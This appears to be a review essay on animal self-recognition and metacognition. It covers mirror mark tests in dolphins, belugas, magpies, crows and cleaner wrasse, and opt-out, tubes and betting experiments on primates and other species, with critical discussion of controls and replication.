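Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, separated sight from touch by drawing a ring around each eye of four dolphins, in yellow dye on one side and transparent dye on the other. Three of the dolphins habitually swam counterclockwise and so showed the mirror their right eye. When the yellow ring was on the left, this preference reversed. Three of the four also spent longer at the mirror when they had a yellow ring than when both rings were transparent.

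The fourth dolphin, Darwin, did not use the mirror. He swam near the surface, which reflects well from below, and turned his yellow-ringed eye up toward it. Loth and colleagues also checked whether dolphins simply like looking at yellow rings. Two dolphins that could watch a marked companion through a net did not look at it longer when its ring was yellow. The dolphins' looks at the mirror averaged only 1.5 seconds, and the extra attention to a yellow ring on the right was not statistically significant. Even so, this is probably the best evidence of self-recognition in any mammal outside the great apes.

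The evidence for belugas is newer but weaker. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes videotapes from the New York Aquarium in 2001. In the first phase, four females had a mirror for about 27 hours. Two, one of which may have had cataracts, hardly approached it. The other two, Natasha and her seven-year-old daughter Maris, rolled over in front of it, opened their mouths, and blew bubbles and bit them.

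Mildener and colleagues argue that such behavior is itself evidence of self-recognition, especially in animals without hands. Maris, a beluga, bit bubbles 34 times at the mirror and never at a clear panel in the same place. But she spent roughly an hour and a half at the mirror and only about three minutes at the panel, where the same rate would produce only about one bite. Belugas also play with bubbles when no mirror is present. The behavior shows self-recognition only if Maris was watching herself do it, and the counts can't establish that.

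Natasha passed one of the 13 mark tests that the researchers could analyze, and Maris passed none of 15. Those figures understate the whales' performance, because each whale came to the mirror after marking in only three tests. In the test that Natasha passed, with the mark behind her right ear, she spent 220 seconds at the mirror, compared with 23 seconds before the marking. She kept the marked side toward the mirror for 85 percent of that time, up from 35 percent. She had never turned a sham-marked area toward the mirror.

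Natasha also pressed the marked spot against the mirror on six of nine laps of the pool before she first turned to show it. She might have done this just because she felt something behind her ear. The sham marks were clear lip gloss or water from a pen, and may have felt different from the black mark. A test with visible and invisible marks on opposite sides of the head, like the one Loth and colleagues used, would help show whether she was responding to the sight or the feel of the mark.

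### Magpies, crows and other birds

Until 2008, no bird had passed the mirror test without training. That year, Prior and colleagues put small colored stickers on the throats of five hand-raised magpies, where the birds could see them only in a mirror. In control trials, they used black stickers, which hardly showed against the black feathers, or replaced the mirror with a plain plate. Two birds, Gerti and Goldie, reached for the sticker with beak or foot significantly more often when it was colored and the mirror was there. They stopped once they had removed it.

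In 2020 another team closely repeated the experiment with eight magpies, and none passed. These birds made most of their movements toward the mark in front of cardboard rather than the mirror. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* (Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar, 2021) reports that the replicating team explained the original result by suggesting that the first magpies may have felt the stickers or touched them by chance.

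The feel of the stickers alone cannot explain the 2008 result, because the same birds almost never touched colored stickers when there was no mirror. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for Gerti, who showed the effect again in additional sessions. But if 40 percent of magpies could pass, the chance of all eight birds in the replication failing would be less than 2 percent. The true share is therefore probably lower, unless it matters a lot that the birds in the replication grew up in the wild.

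Buniyaadi and colleagues reported that four of six Indian house crows passed the mirror test, but Parishar and colleagues found that none of five did. Upbringing cannot explain the conflict, because both teams tested wild-caught birds that they housed alone. Parishar's crows had twice as much time with the mirror, and their stickers were nearly three times as heavy, which should have made the stickers easier to notice. Parishar and colleagues ran most of their tests in 2014, before the positive study appeared, so theirs was not a planned replication and several details differed.

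Parishar and colleagues also tested six zebra finches. Two preened more around a red spot on the throat when they could see it in a mirror, but both also preened more around a black spot that was supposed to be invisible against black feathers. The researchers did not count this as self-recognition.

Catching and holding a bird to mark it may upset it enough to spoil the test. Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species*, avoided this by training ravens and azure-winged magpies to let an experimenter touch them with a brush. They compared the results with earlier ones from carrion crows. No bird in any of the three species tried to reach its mark. The ravens and azure-winged magpies were not indifferent to marks, because they did respond to colored ones on body parts they could see directly, after about half a minute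 on average.

The ravens stayed at the mirror longer when they had a colored mark than when they had an invisible one, but they may simply have found a bird with a red patch more interesting to look at. Researchers might have taken the same result in a dolphin as a sign of self-recognition. A dolphin could also stay longer just because the mark is interesting, so the side it turns to the mirror is better evidence than how long it stays.

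Vanhooland and colleagues also tabulate the other mark tests on the crow family. With their own results included, seven of 98 birds passed: two magpies, four house crows and one Clark's nutcracker. All seven were marked with stickers, and none of the 42 birds marked with dye, chalk or powder passed. This suggests that feeling the sticker may help a bird pass, though the comparison is rough because the species differed and most birds with stickers failed too.

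### Horses, mice and insects

The main worry about the horse evidence is also that the animals may have felt the mark. Baragli and colleagues (2021) tested 14 horses with an invisible mark on their cheeks and then with a colored one. As a group, the horses scratched their faces for longer when the mark was colored. The researchers concluded that the horses used the mirror, since the two marks should feel the same. But adding pigment can change how a substance dries on the skin, and a group average does not show how many individual horses would have passed.

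Yokose and colleagues (2023) put white ink on the foreheads of black mice, which then groomed their heads more in front of a mirror. The effect appeared only with large patches of ink, in mice that were used to mirrors and had lived with other black mice. The researchers concluded that touch was also necessary. The mice were combining what they felt with what they saw, which may involve a model of the body, but they did not pass the test in Gallup's sense because they could feel the mark.

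Among insects, marked paper wasps touched the mirror and not themselves, so they responded to the mark as if it were behind the glass. Vanhooland and colleagues cite a claim that ants pass the mirror test. If true, it would be evidence against the idea that self-recognition needs a large brain, but it is so far nearly the only claim of its kind.

### The strict and generous readings

Gallup and Anderson require self-recognition to appear without training, in more than one animal, and in experiments that other laboratories can reproduce. Vanhooland and colleagues are less strict and accept all the great apes, dolphins, elephants, magpies, house crows and a fish, the cleaner wrasse. *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror* (2023) omits gorillas from its list but adds a "graded" form of the ability in macaques, capuchin and spider monkeys, nutcrackers, zebra finches and pigeons.

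Researchers disagree partly about whether one animal's pass is enough to show that its species can recognize itself. Plotnik and colleagues reason that if Happy recognized herself, elephants have the capacity, however many of them fail. This is correct if her pass was genuine. But researchers have tested many animals, and some will touch a mark by accident. If 5 percent did, about five of the 98 birds tested from the crow family would pass this way, close to the seven passes reported. Accident can't explain four passes among six house crows, though. Either those crows recognized themselves or something else in the experiment, such as a sticker they could feel, led them to touch the mark.

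The two sides also disagree about what an animal without hands must do to pass. Requiring it to touch the mark rules out every dolphin and whale, but counting any unusual behavior at the mirror gives observers too much freedom in deciding what they saw. Loth and colleagues' two rings avoid both problems because the dolphin has to choose a side and the experimenters can measure its choice.

The results for the disputed species have not replicated equally well. Dolphins have positive results from more than one team, the latest with better controls. Elephants have one good session, belugas have one ambiguous session, and the magpie and house crow results both failed to replicate. The strict reading therefore seems too strict about dolphins, while the generous reading overstates the evidence for the two birds. The dolphin evidence matters more to the case for convergence than another positive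 result in an ape would, because if only great apes passed, they could all have inherited the ability from a single shared ancestor.

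## The cleaner wrasse: a small fish that passes the mark test

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a reef fish up to about 15 centimeters long that eats parasites off other fish. Its brain is an ordinary size for a wrasse of its weight, and its lineage split from that of apes roughly 450 million years ago. If it recognizes itself in a mirror, then self-recognition doesn't require a large brain and either evolved more than once or is very old.

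The wrasse is also unusually well suited to the mark test. Its main food is gnathiids, crustaceans one or two millimeters long that look like brown dots on the skin of its "clients." It may deal with clients 3,000 times a day, so it has good reason to notice a brown dot. It has no hands to touch a mark with, but like many fish it scrapes its body against rocks or sand to get rid of parasites. One objection is that a fish so alert to brown dots might react to one in a mirror without taking the reflection to be itself.

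### The first mark test

In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), Kohda, Hotta and colleagues gave ten wild-caught wrasse a mirror that covered one wall of the tank. Seven attacked the reflection at first but stopped within a week. Between the third and fifth days, these fish often made quick, odd movements in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down, which they never made toward a real fish behind glass. The researchers thought the fish might be checking whether the reflection moved when they did.

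The researchers then anesthetized eight fish and injected a small spot of soft plastic under the skin, on the throat in four fish and on the head in the other four. They watched each fish in four conditions: with no mark, with a transparent mark, with a brown mark and the mirror covered, and with a brown mark and the mirror uncovered. Three of the four fish with throat marks scraped their throats, 37 times in total, and only in the last condition. The researchers did not count head scraping because some fish had scraped their faces before they had a colored mark.

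A wrasse bites parasites it finds on client fish, so a simple reflex would have made it bite at the mirror. When the researchers put brown marks on the mirror, the fish neither tried to remove them nor scraped themselves. Kohda and colleagues initially concluded that the wrasse had met the criteria of the mark test but that this did not make it self-aware, a caution they later dropped.

The journal published the paper with a note that expert reviewers had disagreed about it and a critical commentary by its academic editor, the primatologist Frans de Waal. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, de Waal (2019) objects that scraping is a fixed routine in many fish, so it is weaker evidence than something an animal does only at a mirror. He also suspects that the injected marks hurt or itched. The transparent mark controlled for the feel of the injection, but not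 for feeling and seeing a mark together. De Waal thinks the wrasse may have needed both, like the macaques that used mirrors to examine their head implants. He therefore places the fish at the level of monkeys on a graded scale of self-awareness.

Gallup doubted that the fish recognized themselves. He suggested to National Geographic that a wrasse might scrape its throat to alert "another fish" in the mirror to a parasite. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, he added that the species has a "hardwired preoccupation" with such marks. He and Anderson also rejected the result.

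### Colored marks, deep marks and marked neighbors

Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) tested these objections in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. New students repeated the standard test on eight fish. All eight scraped their throats, about 2.3 times an hour on average, when they had a brown mark and could see the mirror, and none did so otherwise. Six more fish received blue, green and brown marks one after another. All six scraped at the brown mark and none scraped at the blue or green ones, so all 14 fish in the two experiments passed with a brown mark.

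The three colored marks were made of the same plastic and injected in the same place, so they should have felt alike. If feeling something and seeing any mark in the mirror were enough, the wrasses would have passed with blue and green marks too. The brown mark came last, after two other injections, so the throat may have been sorer by then. But the eight fish in the first experiment had received only a transparent mark before the brown one.

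To see how wrasse respond to irritation, the researchers injected six other fish about three millimeters deep, rather than less than one millimeter. These fish scraped their throats about equally often with and without a mirror. None of the 14 fish with ordinary marks scraped during two hours without a mirror. The ordinary mark was evidently not irritating enough to cause scraping by itself, though a faint sensation might still have contributed.

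Gallup's signaling explanation predicts that a wrasse should also scrape when it sees a real fish with a parasite. The researchers put brown marks under the skin of six fish that had already passed the mark test, then let them see each other in pairs through glass. None scraped in two hours. This is evidence against both Gallup's explanation and de Waal's, but it isn't decisive, because a neighbor may rarely show its throat at the right moment, whereas a reflection shows its throat whenever the fish tilts up.

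Gallup and Anderson had also pointed out that two macaques that had grown used to a mirror became aggressive again when it was moved. Six wrasse, by contrast, stayed calm when a mirror appeared at the other end of the tank. But Kohda and colleagues acknowledge that the fish could have become used to one particular "other" fish, wherever it appeared.

The color result also matters for other species, because most mark tests use marks that mean nothing to the animal. Chimpanzees are curious enough to investigate them anyway, at least for a while, but a wrasse tested only with blue marks would have failed. Researchers have rarely tried marks that matter to the species. One team put chocolate cream on marmosets, which tried to eat it off the mirror, so a mark the animal cares about does not guarantee a pass.

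### Recognition in photographs

In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) used still photographs to rule out kinesthetic-visual matching, which needs a moving image. They photographed ten wrasse and digitally swapped faces and bodies between each fish and a stranger. They counted the fish's attacks on the pictures before the fish had seen a mirror and after they had passed the mark test.

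| Photograph | Attacks in 5 minutes, before mirror | Attacks in 5 minutes, after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Own face and body | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Stranger's face and body | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| Own face on stranger's body | not shown | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face on own body | not shown | 19.0 |

The fish evidently relied on the face, so movement matching alone can't explain what they learned from the mirror. The researchers think the fish still need movement matching at first, to discover that the face in the mirror is their own.

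Fewer attacks on a face show only that a fish knows it and does not consider it a threat, so the researchers compared how fish responded to their own face and a neighbor's. Territorial fish tolerate a familiar neighbor but often attack one that disappears and comes back. After a day without seeing the mirror or the neighbor, eight wrasse attacked a picture with their own face 1.5 times on average, compared with 9.1 times for the neighbor's face and 17.5 times for a stranger's. But these fish had lived with a mirror for months and had known the neighbor for only days, so they may have attacked their own face least because it was the most familiar.

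The third experiment is harder to explain by familiarity. It used eight wrasse that had lived with a mirror for a week but had never carried a mark. When they saw photographs of themselves with a brown spot added to the throat, six scraped their own throats. None scraped when the photograph of themselves had no spot, or when the spot was on a familiar fish. The wrasse had no mark under their own skin to feel, which answers de Waal's main objection. If Gallup's explanation were right, they should also have scraped to signal to the familiar fish with the spot.

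The numbers are small, though. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three fish passed by scraping once in an hour. Every fish also saw the marked photograph of itself before the unmarked one, so the order could explain part of the difference.

If the result holds up, a wrasse learns what its face looks like and connects that image to its own body. These fish had never seen a spot on their reflection, so they could not have learned that a spot there meant something on their throat. They must have used a more general connection between the body in the picture and their own. This meets the three conditions for a self-model in a narrow way, because what the fish sees changes its estimate of the state of its throat, and that estimate guides its scraping. The estimate was wrong in this experiment, since the fish had clean throats.

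The fish could do all this with a learned template of its face and no further knowledge of itself. Kohda and colleagues claim more, since they count a stored image of one's own face as private self-awareness. Morin disagrees in Scientific American's *This Tiny Fish Can Recognize Itself in Photos*, because a photograph shows a body, not thoughts or emotions. He seems to be right, since wrasse also recognize their neighbors' faces, presumably from stored images, and using such an image does not require awareness of having it. In their 2025 review, Kohda and colleagues say that their definition of private self-awareness does not imply an understanding of other minds or a concept of death. That makes their claim more modest, but it doesn't show that the fish is aware of any mental state.

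### Knowing one's own size

Larger wrasse usually win fights, so a wrasse would benefit from knowing its own size. In *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of unfamiliar wrasse to 15 fish. The wrasse in the photographs were 10 percent larger than the fish viewing them, the same size, or 10 percent smaller. Eight of the fish then had a mirror for a week and passed the mark test, while the other seven had no mirror. All 15 then saw new photographs.

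Before they had a mirror, the eight fish displayed aggressively for about equally long at photographs of larger, same-sized and smaller strangers. Afterward, their first display was shorter toward larger and same-sized strangers than toward smaller ones. A partition kept them from seeing the mirror and the photograph at the same time, so Kobayashi and colleagues infer that the fish compared the stranger with a remembered image of their own body. When the stranger was larger, the fish also swam back and forth between the photograph and the mirror more often, as if to check their own size.

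The statistics support this claim less firmly than the paper's title suggests. Showing that the mirror taught the fish their size would require the effect of photograph size to change more in the mirror group than in the control group, but the full analysis found no such three-way interaction. Among the fish with mirrors, photograph size explained only 14 percent of the variation in the first display after mirror experience, while differences between individual fish explained 74 percent. The researchers suggest that this individual variation may have hidden the interaction, which is possible with so few animals.

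The fish might also go to the mirror to display rather than to measure themselves. They swim alongside it with fins spread, which resembles the display wrasse use against rivals, so a fish facing a larger opponent might be redirecting that display toward its reflection. The researchers reply that a fish simply trying to flee would not keep returning to the photograph, but a fish torn between attacking and retreating might.

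### Recognition within hours

The 2022 study also repeated Gallup's test of marked animals that had never seen a mirror. His chimpanzees had ignored their marks, but five of nine wrasse scraped their throats within two hours. Although they scraped less often than fish used to mirrors, the researchers acknowledged that skeptics could cite the result as evidence against self-recognition.

Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, put brown marks on nine more wrasse before uncovering the mirror. Seven attacked the reflection for between half a minute and half an hour. All nine later approached it, leaned toward it or lined themselves up with it, which the researchers interpret as testing whether it moved with them. Six scraped their throats within two hours, the fastest after about 30 minutes, and all six did so only after this behavior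 had ended.

Sogawa and colleagues argue that learning by association could not work so quickly, so the fish must have been self-aware before they saw a mirror. But some associations form quickly, and in half an hour a fish sees a great deal of evidence that the reflection moves with it. The fish must already have had some model of its body, since it knew how to bring its throat to a rock. It could have connected that model to the reflection within an hour without any richer sense of itself. The experiment also relies on controls from the earlier studies, because it had no group with transparent marks and the researchers watched each fish for only 20 minutes before uncovering the mirror.

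The new timeline also changes the interpretation of the 2019 results. Upside-down swimming and similar movements became common only after the first scrape, so Sogawa and colleagues no longer think the fish use them to test whether the reflection is themselves, and now call the behavior exploring the mirror. Three fish even lifted bits of shrimp, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down. De Waal had called the earlier interpretation speculative, and the later evidence supports him on this point.

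### Whether other laboratories have repeated the work

By their own count, Kohda and colleagues have seen 37 of 38 wrasse pass the mark test when given a brown mark and long access to a large mirror. That rate is much higher than in chimpanzees and can't be explained by chance. But all of these experiments come from one laboratory in Osaka. Although new students ran the 2022 repeat and a Swiss biologist, Redouan Bshary, has been a coauthor since then, no independent laboratory appears to have published a replication. Magpies and house crows also passed in one laboratory but failed in another.

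An outside team could also score the videos more strictly. Scorers have to judge whether a fish has scraped its throat or another part of its body, and in the 2022 study Kohda himself checked the students' counts. The outside blind check in that study covered only how long two fish watched their reflections. For the photograph mark test, the team had observers score five of 16 videos blind, and they agreed closely. It would be especially useful to repeat that test with more fish, photographs in random order, and observers who do not know which photograph each fish is seeing.

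## Metacognition: which animals monitor their own uncertainty

Mirror tests concern an animal's model of its body. An animal may also have a model of what it knows, which would let it register, for example, that it has forgotten where it saw some food. Psychologists call this ability metacognition and divide it into monitoring (judging one's own memory or thinking) and control (acting on that judgment). Eaton, Billette and Vonk (2020), in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, give the example of students who judge how much they have learned (monitoring) and stop studying when it seems enough (control). *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes the standard scheme of Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, in which a higher level of processing contains an imperfect model of a lower one. Monitoring carries information up to the model, and control carries instructions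 down.

Whether animals have metacognition depends partly on how strictly we define it. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) distinguishes declarative from procedural metacognition. Declarative metacognition means using concepts to attribute mental states to oneself, as in the thought "I don't remember her name." Procedural metacognition requires only a feeling of knowing or not knowing that guides behavior. Almost all experiments on animals study the procedural kind. It would be enough for a self-model, provided that the signal guiding the animal tracks the state of its own memory or perception and not just how hard the task looks.

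### How the tests work

The psychologist Robert Hampton has set out four criteria for such experiments (Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*):

1. The animal does a task that the experimenter can score, such as picking out a picture it saw earlier.
2. Its performance varies, so that it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.
3. It also does something that could reflect monitoring, such as skipping a trial.
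4. The experimenter shows that the two are correlated, for example that the animal skips the trials it would have got wrong.

An animal can meet all four criteria without introspecting. Hampton therefore distinguishes private mechanisms from public ones. A psychologist who wants to know whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book has to search her memory, which nobody else can do for her. She can also judge that she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, but a friend could predict that just as well. Private metacognition is a case of privileged access, and most of the dispute is about whether any animal has it.

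J. David Smith's team published the first such experiment on an animal in 1995. A bottlenose dolphin heard a tone and had to press the left paddle if it was 2100 hertz and the right paddle if it was lower. The lower tones ranged from 1200 to 2099 hertz, and the dolphin made more mistakes as they approached 2100. The team then added a third paddle, which ended the trial and started a new one with a 1200-hertz tone that the dolphin always got right. The dolphin rarely pressed this paddle after very low tones and pressed it more often as the tones approached 2100 hertz.

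The dolphin also looked uncertain. Near 2100 hertz it slowed, wavered between the paddles, and swept its head from side to side with its mouth open. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* (Allritz, McEwen and Call, 2021) reports that the wavering peaked at the same tones as the use of the third paddle, and often came just before it. The experiment satisfied Hampton's criteria, but he points out that the dolphin could have passed without monitoring its own uncertainty. It might have learned only that tones in a certain range brought few rewards.

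Hampton's own experiment, published in 2001, was harder to pass that way. It tested the memory of rhesus macaques in four steps:

1. The monkey studied a picture.
2. The picture disappeared for a delay, which Hampton had lengthened during training until the monkeys got some tests right and some wrong.
3. At the end of the delay, before seeing the test, the monkey chose whether to take it. On some trials it had no option to decline.
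4. If it took the test, it had to pick out the studied picture and got a favorite food only if it was right. If it declined, it got a less preferred food for certain.

The forced trials measure how well the monkey remembers on average. Suppose it remembers the picture on 60 of every 100 trials and guesses among four pictures on the other 40. It will then get 60 + 10 = 70 percent of forced tests right. If it declines tests at random, it will also get 70 percent of the tests it chooses right. But if it declines half of the tests for which it has forgotten the picture and none of the others, it will take 80 tests and get 65 right, or 81 percent. A monkey that just likes the sure reward will decline more often, but this won't raise its accuracy. (Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, accordingly treats bias and metacognition as separate traits.)

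Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on those he forced them to take. To manipulate their memory directly, he showed no picture on some trials, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after long delays than after short ones.

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter devised a test that needs much less training. The experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, in view of the animal or behind a barrier. The animal may choose only one tube, but it can first bend down and look through them. If it monitors its own knowledge, it should look first when it didn't see where the food went and choose right away when it did. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans did this, and rhesus macaques later did too.

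Animals can also bet on answers they have already given. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace showed macaques six pictures one at a time, then nine together, including one of the six. The monkey had to touch the picture it had seen before and then, before learning whether it was right, choose between two icons. The risky icon brought a large reward if the answer was correct and nothing if it was wrong, while the safe icon brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after mistakes.

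Michael Beran's team had chimpanzees wager on their answers without using icons. A machine some distance from the screen dispensed food for correct answers, and a chimpanzee lost the food if it didn't get there in time. The chimpanzees were more likely to set off before any feedback when they had answered correctly.

### Learned cues

An animal can decline hard trials just because it has learned which stimuli lead to low rewards. Suppose it sorts lines into short (under 5 centimeters) and long (over 5). It gets three pellets for a correct answer, none for a mistake, and two for declining.

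| Line length (cm) | Accuracy | Average pellets for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 100% | 3.0 | Answer |
| 2 or 8 | 90% | 2.7 | Answer |
| 3 or 7 | 80% | 2.4 | Answer |
| 4 or 6 | 60% | 1.8 | Decline |

Ordinary reward learning could teach the animal to decline the 4- and 6-centimeter lines and answer the rest. If all the lengths are equally common, it will get 82.5 percent of forced trials right and 90 percent of the trials it chooses to answer. Its higher accuracy on chosen trials looks metacognitive, even though it has learned only about the lines.

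Changing the stimuli tests for this rule. If the lines now run from 11 to 19 centimeters, with the boundary at 15, an animal following the rule has no reason to decline the 14- and 16-centimeter lines until it learns that they also lead to poor results, whereas an animal that monitors its uncertainty should decline them at once. Macaques in several experiments have carried the decline response over to new tasks, and Kornell's monkeys carried their betting over from perceptual tests to a memory test. Smith's team also delayed the feedback, giving a monkey all its rewards and penalties for a set of trials together at the end, which made it hard to learn which stimuli had led to poor results.

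A subtler possibility is harder to exclude, which is that the animal declines whenever a line looks middling in length. No animal sees length exactly, so the same line can look different from trial to trial. Suppose a 4-centimeter line looks like 3 centimeters on 25 percent of trials, 4 on 35 percent, 6 on 30 percent and 7 on 10 percent. An animal forced to answer will be right when the line looks like 3 or 4 centimeters, which is 60 percent of the time. If it declines whenever the line looks like 4 or 6 centimeters, it will answer on 35 percent of trials and be right on 25 of every 35 answers, or 71 percent. It does better on the trials it accepts even though all the lines are the same length and it doesn't represent how reliable its eyesight is. The image classifier's low confidence is ambiguous in the same way.

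Crystal and Foote (2009) argue in *Metacognition in animals* that formal models of low-level mechanisms can reproduce the data from existing tests, so the field needs new tests. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) reply in *Animal Metacognition* that learned associations explain some of the important results poorly.

Memory tests are the best evidence for Smith's side, because what the animal sees doesn't necessarily show whether it has forgotten. In a 1998 experiment, Smith's team showed monkeys four random shapes one after another, then a single shape, and asked whether it was one of the four. Like people, the monkeys remembered the first and last shapes best. They also declined more tests on the middle shapes, even though nothing about a shape on the screen showed where it had been in the list.

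Hampton's 2001 experiment is better evidence still, since the monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before they saw it. Eaton and colleagues repeat the objection that the monkeys may have used a long delay as a cue to decline. That could explain why they declined more after longer delays, but not why they declined when Hampton had shown them no picture, or why they were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones after the same delay.

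In another experiment, Washburn's team disrupted one macaque's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain and left the stimuli unchanged. The monkey still declined trials appropriately, even though it could not have learned from any cue on the screen that its memory had just failed. The result needs repeating because the experiment tested only one monkey.

### Hesitation as a cue

An animal that doesn't know the answer tends to hesitate, and it could learn to decline a trial whenever it hesitates. Baker, one of the two monkeys in the 1998 experiment, may have done this. He was very accurate at recognizing that a shape had not been in the list, but he declined those trials more than any others. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow to answer them, because a monkey that used its own slowness as a cue would decline slow trials even when it was likely to answer correctly.

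An animal that must choose whether to take a test before seeing it can't base that choice on how long it hesitates over the answer. Bets placed after the answer don't rule this out. Kornell's monkeys answered more slowly when they were wrong and when they went on to bet low, so they could have based their bets on their speed. Hampton concedes that even in his experiment, a monkey might have noticed from its posture or general arousal that it had not been paying attention. But this would explain the trials with no picture only if seeing a picture is what makes the monkey attentive.

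Hampton counts hesitation as a public cue, because an observer can see it too. Allritz and colleagues are less sure that using it should disqualify an animal from having metacognition. People also use hesitation to judge themselves. In data from 4,089 people, those who took longer to answer reported less confidence (average correlation −0.24). Allritz and colleagues measured hesitation in three chimpanzees that had learned to touch five pictures in a fixed order. When the chimpanzees saw only two of the pictures and had to touch the earlier one first, their hands wavered more between pictures that were harder to order, though they rarely made mistakes.

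The chimpanzees had no option to decline, so the experiment shows only that they wavered and not that they used their wavering as information. An animal that treated its own wavering as a sign of ignorance would be using information about itself, but it would be relying on a model of its behavior, which would not give it privileged access to its memory.

### Response competition

Many tests offer the decline option at the same time as the answers. An animal that knows the answer chooses it immediately, while one that doesn't know isn't drawn to any answer and so is more likely to decline, whether or not it has registered its own ignorance. The tubes task has the same weakness, because an animal that saw where the food went may grab that tube before it looks inside.

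Separating the two choices in time solves this problem. Hampton asked before the test, and Kornell asked afterward. Many apparent successes have disappeared when researchers separated the choices. Orangutans and gorillas tended to take one guaranteed grape when they didn't know which cup hid two, but only one orangutan and one gorilla still did so when they had to decide before the memory test.

In the tubes task, researchers can instead vary the quality of the food. If an animal that knows where the food is looks less because the food attracts it, better food should make it look even less. Call found the opposite in great apes, which made more unnecessary checks when the food was better. He compares this to checking for one's passport several times before a trip, because looking takes little effort and a mistake can have serious consequences. The apes may also simply have enjoyed looking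 at good food.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, ran a similar experiment on ten free-ranging monkeys at a feeding site in Japan. The experimenter hid either a peanut or a less popular piece of sweet potato or carrot in one of four tubes. She put her fingers into only that tube, so that the monkey could tell where the food was, or into all four, so that it couldn't. She also varied the height of the apparatus, because the monkeys had to bend further to look into a low one. If a monkey had merely learned to look into the tubes after seeing a certain kind of hiding, making it harder to look should reduce its looking equally whether or not it could tell where the food was.

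The macaques instead cut back mainly on the looks they didn't need, as apes do. Response competition predicts that they would look less when the food was better, but they didn't. Another proposal is that an animal that doesn't know where the food is searches until it finds some. This fits poorly with Call's finding that some apes looked less after hearing the food rattle inside a tube. With two tubes, apes also sometimes looked into the empty one and then chose the other without checking it. They rarely did this when there were more tubes, and macaques have shown no clear sign of it.

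### Risk and anxiety

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that animals respond to uncertainty but doubts that they represent it. On his view, an animal in an opt-out test may judge that one option is risky, or feel anxious and choose whatever relieves the anxiety. In the tubes task, it may look because not knowing makes it curious. The psychologist Josef Perner describes the general problem as the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. An uncertain animal may decline a test without knowing that it is uncertain.

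No behavioral control rules out anxiety as well as making the animal choose before the test rules out response competition, because anxiety would also spread to new tasks, survive delayed feedback and arise before a test. But the anxiety explanation may not fully exclude metacognition. If anxiety rises whenever the animal's memory of a picture is weak, regardless of the picture, then it carries information about the animal's memory, and the animal uses that information. This is close to what procedural metacognition means. Carruthers's argument is stronger against declarative metacognition, which none of these experiments demonstrates.

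### Separating confidence from accuracy in the brain

Several experiments on macaques show that an animal's confidence is more than the strength of its memory, because confidence judgments can be impaired while memory stays intact. Subias and colleagues report in their review that when Miyamoto's team temporarily shut down particular regions of the frontal cortex, the monkeys became worse at judging their memories but remembered just as well as before. In other experiments, disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, impaired the monkeys' confidence judgments but not their accuracy. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, did not impair confidence judgments about spatial memory.

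Washburn's magnetic pulses had roughly the opposite effect. They disrupted the memory, but the monkey's choices still suited what it could remember. Together these results suggest that one process stores the memory and another reads it to guide the choice, much as in Nelson and Narens's scheme. In one of the frontal experiments, the monkeys began to rely on their reaction times only after the disruption, which suggests that they normally used better information.

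Even animals with healthy brains can misjudge how well they remember something. Ferrigno's team gave macaques a memory test with high- and low-contrast pictures. Contrast changed how confidently the monkeys bet but not how often they were right. People have similar illusions, so Subias and colleagues take this as a further sign of metacognition. But the result also shows that the monkeys' confidence depended partly on how the pictures looked, not just on the strength of their memories.

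*Knowing Ourselves Together* accepts that the frontal experiments, some of them on rodents, may reveal a second-order computation, one that operates on the results of another. It suggests that this computation could still be automatic and that animals could acquire it through simple reward learning. This may explain how the monkeys come to monitor their memory, but it doesn't bear on whether they do. Hampton (2019) concludes that some of the monkeys' metacognition seems to rest on private mental states, a firmer view than he took ten years earlier.

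### The record across species

| Animal | Result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Look when ignorant; go to collect food more often after correct answers | Few tests of declining |
| Bonobos | Look when ignorant | Only the tubes task |
| Orangutans and gorillas | Look when ignorant; decline when information is missing | Only one of each declined before the test |
| Rhesus macaques | Pass opt-out, tubes and betting tests | Long training in most experiments |
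| Capuchin monkeys | Mixed on opt-out and information-seeking tests; passed one test of confidence after answering | Many needless looks; rarely decline |
| Lemurs (three species) | No sign of it in the tubes task | One study |
| Bottlenose dolphin | Declined hard tones | One animal; all rival explanations open |
| Rats | Declined hard judgments of duration | No test with new stimuli in that experiment |
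| Dogs | Looked when ignorant in one study but not in others | Results depend on the setup |
| Pigeons | Mostly negative; some success at judging answers already given | Failed when choosing before the test |
| Large-billed crows | Judged answers already given | Failed when choosing before the test |
| Eurasian jays | Three of seven mostly declined hard trials | No forced trials |
| Honeybees | Left hard trials more often | Learned cues may be enough |

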